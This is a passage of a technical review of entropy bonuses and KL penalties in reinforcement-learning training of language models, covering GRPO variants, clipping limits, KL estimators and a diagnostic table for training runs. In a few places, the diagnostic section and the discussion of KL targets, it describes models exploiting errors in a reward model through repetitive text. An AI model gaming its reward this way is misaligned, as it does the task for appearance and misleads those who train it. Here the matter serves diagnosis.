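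TRE also did well when a reward model scored chat replies. That result is weaker evidence of quality, because the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

### Encouraging variety at uncertain points

Most tokens in a solution complete a word, copy a number or follow a format, and only a few determine how the argument continues. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds high entropy at connecting words such as "because" and "however", and at points where a model checks or corrects its work. Its method adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, but does not differentiate that term. This gives more credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points without directly pushing the model towards even probabilities.

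*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies an entropy bonus only to plausible tokens at critical points. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly give each position a score that is high when the plausible tokens, especially the top two, have similar probabilities, and they put most of the bonus on high-scoring positions. They also add a penalty if the average entropy at these positions drops too far below its starting level.

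Yang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. With their method, its accuracy averaged 32.7% on five tests, compared with 30.3% for GRPO and 32.4% for a bonus whose weight adapts during training. The differences were larger when they took the most common answer from several replies, with scores of 41.6%, 35.5% and 38.7% respectively. Removing the selection of positions lowered their method's 41.6% to 38.3%, and removing the entropy penalty lowered it to 38.8%. Three of the tests have only 30 problems each, so a few problems could account for much of these differences.

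A related method uses no entropy bonus and updates the model only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as PPO on MATH. On Countdown, it did worse than PPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one.

### Changing the clipping limits

Another way to preserve entropy is to change the limit on how far updates can move a token's probability. GRPO normally makes several updates from one batch of replies and limits them with PPO's clipping, usually at 1.2 times the token's probability at the start of the batch. This restricts unlikely tokens most. A token at 0.1% can only rise to 0.12%, whereas the limit for a token at 90% is above 100% and so has no effect.

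Qiying Yu and colleagues' training system DAPO (2025) raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If every batch multiplied a token's probability by the upper limit, the token would need 26 batches instead of 35 to go from 0.1% to 50%. DAPO also drops the KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues found that the updates clipping removes above the upper limit tended to increase entropy, while those it removes below the lower limit tended to reduce it. Raising the upper limit therefore lets through more of the updates that preserve variety. *CE-GPPO* finds that most clipped tokens have low probability, and keeps part of their effect on training. Chen and colleagues vary the limits with the token's probability and the stage of training, so that entropy can rise early and fall later.

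The measured benefit of the wider clipping limit varies. It raised the average score by about one point in Cui and colleagues' tests, and from 45.5 to 49.8 in Xu and colleagues' tests on the seven-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues also tested plain GRPO with a single update from each batch, so that the replies always came from the current policy and training did not rely on clipping. This scored 50.1 even though entropy still collapsed, so preserving entropy does not explain the improvement.

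### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues' own method, on-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), starts from that single-update version. For each token, it estimates whether the update will raise or lower entropy. It then adds up the predicted increases, I, and the sizes of the predicted decreases, D, and calculates

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

The method multiplies the updates that increase entropy by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If the predicted decreases in entropy total D = 3 and the predicted increases total I = 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the predicted changes cancel. The estimate treats each token's score as separately adjustable, which is not true of a neural network.

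The table compares methods on the seven-billion-parameter model. The first column of results shows the average accuracy over six tests, and the others show results for the 2024 AIME.

| Training | Six tests, one attempt | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 26.7 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 32.6 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
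| DAPO's wider clipping | 49.8 | 30.5 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 32.6 | 60.1 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 34.5 | 62.4 |

OPEFO scores 6.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. Making one update per batch accounts for 4.6 of those points, and balancing accounts for the other 2.3. On a second model, with four billion parameters, balancing added 1.8 points. These scores are probably a little too high for every method, because Xu and colleagues used the same tests to choose which saved version of each model to report.

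The evidence for the adaptive λ is weaker than it first appears. Xu and colleagues also fixed λ at 0.001, its average value during training, and scored 49.8. They report this as a moderate improvement over single-update GRPO, from 45.5, but 45.5 is the score of ordinary GRPO. Single-update GRPO scored 50.1, so fixing λ brought no improvement over it.

The plain entropy bonus helped in these tests, raising average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 2.3 points on the larger model and 3.2 on the smaller one. But training became unstable after about 400 steps, when entropy rose out of control and the replies became much longer. A developer could still benefit by stopping before that point, but would need to notice it in time.

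### One attempt or many

Accuracy on one attempt and success over many attempts can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. By contrast, a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem scores 20% with one attempt but 99.9% with 32, if the attempts are independent.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered success over many attempts, sometimes below that of the model before this training. This suggests that training can concentrate probability on solutions the model could already find.

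An entropy bonus reversed this on hard problems for Slocum and colleagues' preference-trained models, but it had the opposite effect in Xu and colleagues' results. There, the bonus raised accuracy on one AIME attempt from 26.7% to 31.7% and cut success over 32 attempts from 59.8% to 50.1%, a drop of about three problems out of 30. The figures also seem to contain an error, since the model's success rate is lower with 16 attempts (43.9%) than with eight (46.9%).

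Keeping entropy high did not reliably produce a wider range of correct solutions either. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov performed about as well as ordinary GRPO over 32 AIME attempts. Varied wording and varied wrong answers both raise entropy, but neither helps to solve more problems.

### Rewarding confidence instead

Shivam Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse of an entropy bonus, training models only to reduce the entropy of their own replies, with no correct answers provided. On mathematics and coding problems, a model with seven billion parameters did about as well as, or better than, versions trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples.

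This can work when a model's most likely answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer the rest of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises its accuracy to 69%. If the model is right only 30% of the time at first, the same step lowers its accuracy to 16%. Sharpening therefore brings out knowledge the model already has, but it also makes existing mistakes more frequent.

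Without another term to stop it, minimising entropy leads to a policy that gives one reply to each problem, right or wrong. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues tested several rewards based on a model's own confidence. Performance improved early in training but later fell below its starting level. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Minimising entropy briefly can therefore help some models, but continuing for long causes the collapse that an entropy bonus is meant to prevent.

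### What causes the collapse?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the objective itself. It considers a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

where p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage. If both outcomes earn the same reward and do better than average, the likelier one grows faster. In the mathematics question, algebra starts out five times as likely as diagrams and equally rewarding. By the time guessing has fallen to 1%, this equation makes algebra 60 times as likely, and at 0.1% about 190 times.

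But the objective doesn't require this collapse, because average reward is the same for any mixture of algebra and diagrams. The natural policy gradient maximises the same objective but keeps their ratio at five to one, because it doesn't multiply the advantage by the probability. The update rule therefore causes the collapse. The paper describes collapse as inevitable whatever the regularisation, but its equation omits the terms that an entropy bonus or KL penalty would add.

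The proposed correction divides each reward by how often that outcome occurs in the group of replies. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. In a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus settled on one of them, while the corrected version found all four. For a mathematics problem with a single right answer, the correction would not preserve different methods of solving it unless the program counted them as different outcomes.

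Dymetman emphasises the direction of the KL penalty and the limits on what a network can represent. A KL penalty alone keeps the reference's proportions among correct replies, so as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference with all incorrect replies removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. A real network may not be able to represent that distribution, in which case it has to trade correctness against variety.

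Dymetman's example has five possible replies, three of which are correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct replies much as the reference does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same reply 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Dymetman suggests minimising the forward KL from the filtered model instead, which penalises a policy for dropping correct replies. The reverse KL to that model would be infinite for any network that ever makes a mistake.

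*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse. It also lists the clipping limit, the variety of the training data and the number of updates per batch as influences. The number of updates can't be the main cause, because Xu and colleagues saw much the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight.

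These explanations are mostly compatible. Average reward doesn't depend on how varied the correct replies are, and common update rules favour replies that are already likely. A weak reverse KL penalty may not prevent the resulting loss of variety when the model can't represent the ideal policy.

### The KL penalty in current practice

Developers disagree about whether reasoning models need a KL penalty. Standard GRPO includes one, but DAPO and several later systems leave it out. Dymetman reports that their developers consider the penalty too conservative when a model has to learn long chains of reasoning. The penalty is also less necessary as a guard against a faulty reward, because a program that checks answers is usually harder to exploit than a reward model. Cui and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also set the weight of the ordinary penalty to zero in their experiments.

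In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues kept the KL penalty but periodically reset the reference to a recent version of the model. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model continued to improve for more than 2,000 steps. They also used DAPO's wider clipping and a broad mix of tasks, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

Practice also varies for agents that use tools. Search-R1, a 2025 method for training models to use a search engine, has a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The stabilised version of RAGEN, a 2025 system for training agents over several turns, removes the penalty and widens the clipping range.

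An entropy weight may be harder to choose for agents than for models that solve a problem in one reply. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with more than 30 turns and a reward only at the end. An agent might benefit from trying different approaches in the early turns and acting precisely in the later ones. But the same network makes the decisions in every turn, so changing its entropy in one part of the task also affects the other parts.

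Limiting specific updates can also work for agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, reports that Clip-Cov kept entropy from collapsing after earlier attempts had failed. Clip-Cov limited updates only for the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance. Average entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on simple questions improved.

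## How are the two weights set and computed in practice?

Developers either fix α and β in advance, or set a target for entropy or KL divergence and have the program adjust the weights to reach it. In both cases, the same value can have very different effects depending on how the code scales rewards, combines tokens and estimates the KL divergence.

### Weights are in units of reward

An entropy weight α of 0.1 has a large effect if the available actions differ by 0.05 in reward, and almost none if they differ by 100. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add that rewards also change in size as the policy improves. A robot that has learned to run receives far more reward per step than one that keeps falling over, so an α that suited the start of training may be too small later.

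One remedy is to standardise the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescale their reward model so that scores for the starting model's replies have mean 0 and variance 1. With β = 0.1, each nat of KL divergence (the unit for natural logarithms) then lowers the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation.

GRPO standardises rewards within each group of replies instead, dividing them by the group's standard deviation σ. For a single update, the objective is

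E[r]/σ + αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref) = (1/σ) [E[r] + ασH(π) − βσKL(π‖π_ref)]

In units of the original reward, the weights are therefore ασ and βσ, which vary from prompt to prompt. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, σ is √[p(1 − p)]. The table shows the effective weights for printed values of α = 0.001 and β = 0.01.

| Success rate | σ | Effective α | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
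| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Regularisation is strongest on problems the model solves half the time, and it weakens as the model masters them. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that with 0/1 rewards and very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This can change the optimum. If a model starts out right half the time and β is 1, the optimal policy is right 73% of the time with the raw reward and always right with the arcsine version. In practice, training slows before that point because all-correct groups give no reward signal.

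### Adding up tokens or averaging them

The KL divergence of a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. If a program subtracts β times the average divergence per token from the reply's reward, rather than β times the sum, the effective weight on the sum is β divided by the number of tokens. With β = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the effective weight is 0.00001.

GRPO averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of each reply, so the division doesn't change their ratio within a reply. But it gives each token in a 500-token reply ten times the influence of a token in a 5,000-token reply. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, so that every token counts equally. Anyone copying a weight from another project needs to know which terms the code averages and over which tokens.

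### Fixed values

The simplest way to set a weight is to try several constants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people rated InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results.

The table gives examples from different fields. The ranges are starting points for a search, because few of these projects scale their rewards in the same way.

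| Use | Reward | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games (KLENT) | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Simulated robots (SAC) | Depends on the task | 0.2, or automatic | None |
| Chat models (InstructGPT) | Reward model score | None | 0.01–0.02 |
| Chat models (DPO) | Implied by people's choices | None | 0.01–0.1 |
| Reasoning models (GRPO variants) | 0 or 1, divided by σ | 0–0.01 | 0 or 0.001 |

### Setting a target entropy

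Haarnoja and colleagues let the designer of a soft actor-critic agent choose a minimum average entropy H̄ instead of α. The agent then maximises reward subject to that minimum, and α becomes the multiplier that enforces it. They reject using one fixed entropy for every state, because an agent should act more randomly where the best action is uncertain than where it is clear.

The program adjusts α by gradient descent on

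J(α) = α(H − H̄)

where H is the policy's current average entropy. The slope is H − H̄, so with learning rate λ each update is

α ← α − λ(H − H̄)

Dual gradient descent, or dual ascent with the signs reversed, raises α when entropy is too low and lowers it when entropy is too high, but never below zero.

The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the running robot HalfCheetah. An entropy of −1 per dimension is that of a uniform choice over about 18% of the available range. If the current entropy is −4, which is 2 above the target, one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0003 lowers α by 0.0003 × 2 = 0.0006, for example from 0.2 to 0.1994. Haarnoja and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so their changes would differ.

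The entropy target does not depend on the reward scale. If every reward is multiplied by ten, α settles at ten times its earlier value and the policy stays the same. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a study of underwater vehicles, gives this as the reason for using the method, with a target of −18 for 18 action dimensions. Haarnoja and colleagues report that automatic adjustment worked well on all their simulated robots without separate tuning for each. But a single α for all states fell short on tasks that needed precise actions.

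The default target is not always suitable. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which also trains an underwater vehicle, uses a target of −1.8 and keeps α at or above 0.018 so that the bonus never vanishes. Another option is annealing, which reduces the policy's randomness on a schedule. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target entropy during training, and α adjusts to match. A designer can also lower α directly, but the effect on the policy then depends on the reward scale.

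The same update works alongside a fixed KL penalty. In the mathematics question with β = 0.5, the optimal policy has an entropy of 0.89 when α is zero. An entropy target of 1.0 would raise α to about 0.24, while a target of 0.8 would leave α at zero because the KL penalty already keeps entropy above that target.

### Setting a target KL divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

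e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 8 nats and a current divergence of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, for example from 0.05 to 0.051. At that maximum rate, doubling β takes about 35 updates.

Slow adjustment can cause problems when the policy moves quickly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained a model using PPO with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Reward began to fall midway through training, which the paper attributes to the KL term growing large enough to dominate the reward. Without any KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but moved much further from the starting model.

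A target also encourages the policy to diverge from the reference by the full amount allowed. Whenever the divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β, even if the remaining gains in reward come from errors in the reward model. A fixed β doesn't have this problem, because the policy stays close to the reference when moving away wouldn't increase the reward.

### Adaptive entropy control for language models

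When the Skywork team tested fixed entropy weights of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner with larger weights. In an earlier experiment, however, 0.005 had prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and given higher test scores. The team concluded that the right weight depends heavily on the training data and is hard to choose in advance.

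Its alternative, adaptive entropy control, uses a target entropy of 0.2 per token and a stored coefficient c that starts at zero. After each step, c rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The program sets α to c while entropy is at or below the target, and to zero otherwise.

For example, if entropy stays at 0.15 for three steps, c rises to 0.015. If entropy then jumps to 0.22, the bonus switches off at once and c falls to 0.010. This switch probably explains why the method can use weights that caused collapse when they were fixed. The printed rule lets c become negative while entropy is above the target, which would produce an entropy penalty once entropy fell below the target. The report elsewhere requires α to be at least zero, so a program should not let c fall below zero.

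With this rule, entropy generally stayed above 0.2 throughout Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's training, and the model's AIME score rose steadily. In the report's ablation experiments, both adaptive control and wider clipping stabilised entropy and improved test performance. But a run with one update per batch and no entropy control scored 69.2% on the 2024 AIME, nearly as high as the team's final general model of the same size. Adaptive control may therefore matter most when training makes several updates from each batch, as it did for the mathematics model.

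### In the reward or in the loss

A program can add entropy to the reward, as soft actor-critic does, so that the agent gets credit for reaching states where its later choices will be varied. It can instead include a term for the entropy of each current choice in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This is simpler, but it ignores how an action changes later entropy.

Suppose the model that writes "Yes.", "No." or "No!" earns the same reward for all three replies, and there is no KL penalty. With entropy in the reward, the optimal policy gives each reply a probability of one third, so it starts with "No" two thirds of the time. With entropy in the loss, training evens out each choice separately, so the model starts with "No" half the time and the replies have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Their entropy is 1.04, below the maximum of 1.10.

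A KL penalty in the loss has the same limitation. An early token can lead to text that the reference would rarely write, but the loss penalises only the later tokens for this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the correct adjustment for a token includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it:

advantage of token i − β Σ log [π(a_j)/π_ref(a_j)], summed over j ≥ i

The paper's method, FRPO, calculates this sum and adds it after GRPO has standardised the rewards. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts, averaged over six problem sets using the paper's results.

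| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| KL penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| KL penalty in the reward, before standardising | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO did best on the smallest and largest models, but the ordinary penalty in the loss did slightly better on the middle-sized one, so the more correct gradient does not guarantee a better result.

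Putting the KL penalty in the reward before standardising failed every time. One likely reason is that when all the replies in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. Ziegler and colleagues also put the penalty in the reward, but they used PPO without this group standardisation.

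### Estimating KL divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence for a reply would require a sum over every possible reply. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual shortcut: sample a reply from the current model, run the reference model on the same text, and compare the log-probabilities. Two common estimators for a sampled token are

k1 = −log u

k3 = u − 1 − log u

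where u = π_ref(a)/π(a). Both have the right average when the samples come from π, because u then averages 1 as long as π can choose everything the reference can.

If the driver's habit is to use the back road 25% of the time and the current policy uses it 50% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.144. The k1 estimate is 0.69 after a trip on the back road and −0.41 after one on the main road. The k3 estimates are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.144, but k3 varies much less and is never negative.

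A correct average value does not guarantee a correct gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, start from a general identity for any quantity f that depends on the policy:

∇E[f] = E[f ∇log π + ∇f]

The first term reflects how a change in the policy alters which actions it samples, and the second reflects how that change alters f for a given action. A program that puts an estimate in the loss and differentiates the estimate gets only the second term.

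For k1, that term averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. For k3, it gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse. The table shows the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the back road.

| Method | Back road 50% of the time | Back road 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.25 | 0.74 |
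| k1 in the reward | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Near the reference, k3 in the loss is a good approximation. Far from it, the pull can be many times too strong, and it is noisy because almost all of it comes from the rare trips on the main road. This may help explain why, when Skywork used k3 in the loss with a β of only 0.001, the second stage of training quickly pulled the model back towards the reference and its AIME score hardly improved. The team then set β to zero for all its released models.

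GRPO's penalty has another problem when the program makes several updates from one batch. The replies come from an older policy π_old, so each estimate needs an importance weight π(a)/π_old(a) to correct for the difference between that policy and the current one, π. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits this weight. If the driver's old policy used the back road half the time and the current one uses it 60% of the time, the k3 average is 0.269 without the weight instead of 0.274.

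That difference is small, but differentiating the weight along with k3 also restores the gradient's missing first term, even when the old and current policies are still identical. The correction works token by token, so it leaves out effects on later tokens. Zhang and colleagues report scores up to six points higher than DAPO's on AIME problems, but they also changed the clipping and updated the reference during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone.

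### Reading a training run

Before changing a weight, it helps to check the measurements:

1. Record the raw reward, the entropy per token and the KL divergence per reply, before any standardising.
2. Check that the KL divergence from a fixed reference starts at about zero if training starts from that reference.
3. Check the average of k1 over many replies. If it stays clearly negative, the samples do not come from the policy whose probabilities the program is using, perhaps because the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens.
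4. Multiply entropy and KL divergence by their effective weights, and compare their variation between replies with the variation in reward.

The pattern of the three curves then suggests what to change first.

| Reward | Entropy | KL from the starting model | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Near its starting level | Near zero, or falling towards it | β too high | Lower β |
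| Falling, often with longer replies | Rising sharply | Rising | α too high | Lower α, or switch it off above a target |
| Rises early, then flat | Near zero | Levelling off | Entropy collapse | Fewer updates per batch, then a small or adaptive α |
| Rising, while separate quality tests get worse | Rising or falling | Rising steadily | Errors in the reward | Raise β and correct the reward |
| Falling after an early rise | Rising or falling | High, with β increasing | KL controller reacting too late | Higher starting β |

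Reading the generated text can settle doubtful cases. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive special characters as signs that a model is over-optimising its reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) associates large KL divergences with repetitive text that exploits the reward, and discards every run whose divergence ended above 20.

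Entropy also falls when learning succeeds, so falling entropy alone is not a reason to raise α. A stronger sign of collapse is that success over many attempts stops improving or falls while single-attempt accuracy rises. If reward drops after α is raised, the higher total temperature may be the cause, and lowering β by the same amount would test this.

With a moving reference, the program should record the divergence from the original model separately, because the KL term in the objective does not measure it. Repeating a run with another random seed is also worthwhile before attributing a problem to either weight, since Ziegler and colleagues saw large differences in KL divergence between runs with identical settings.
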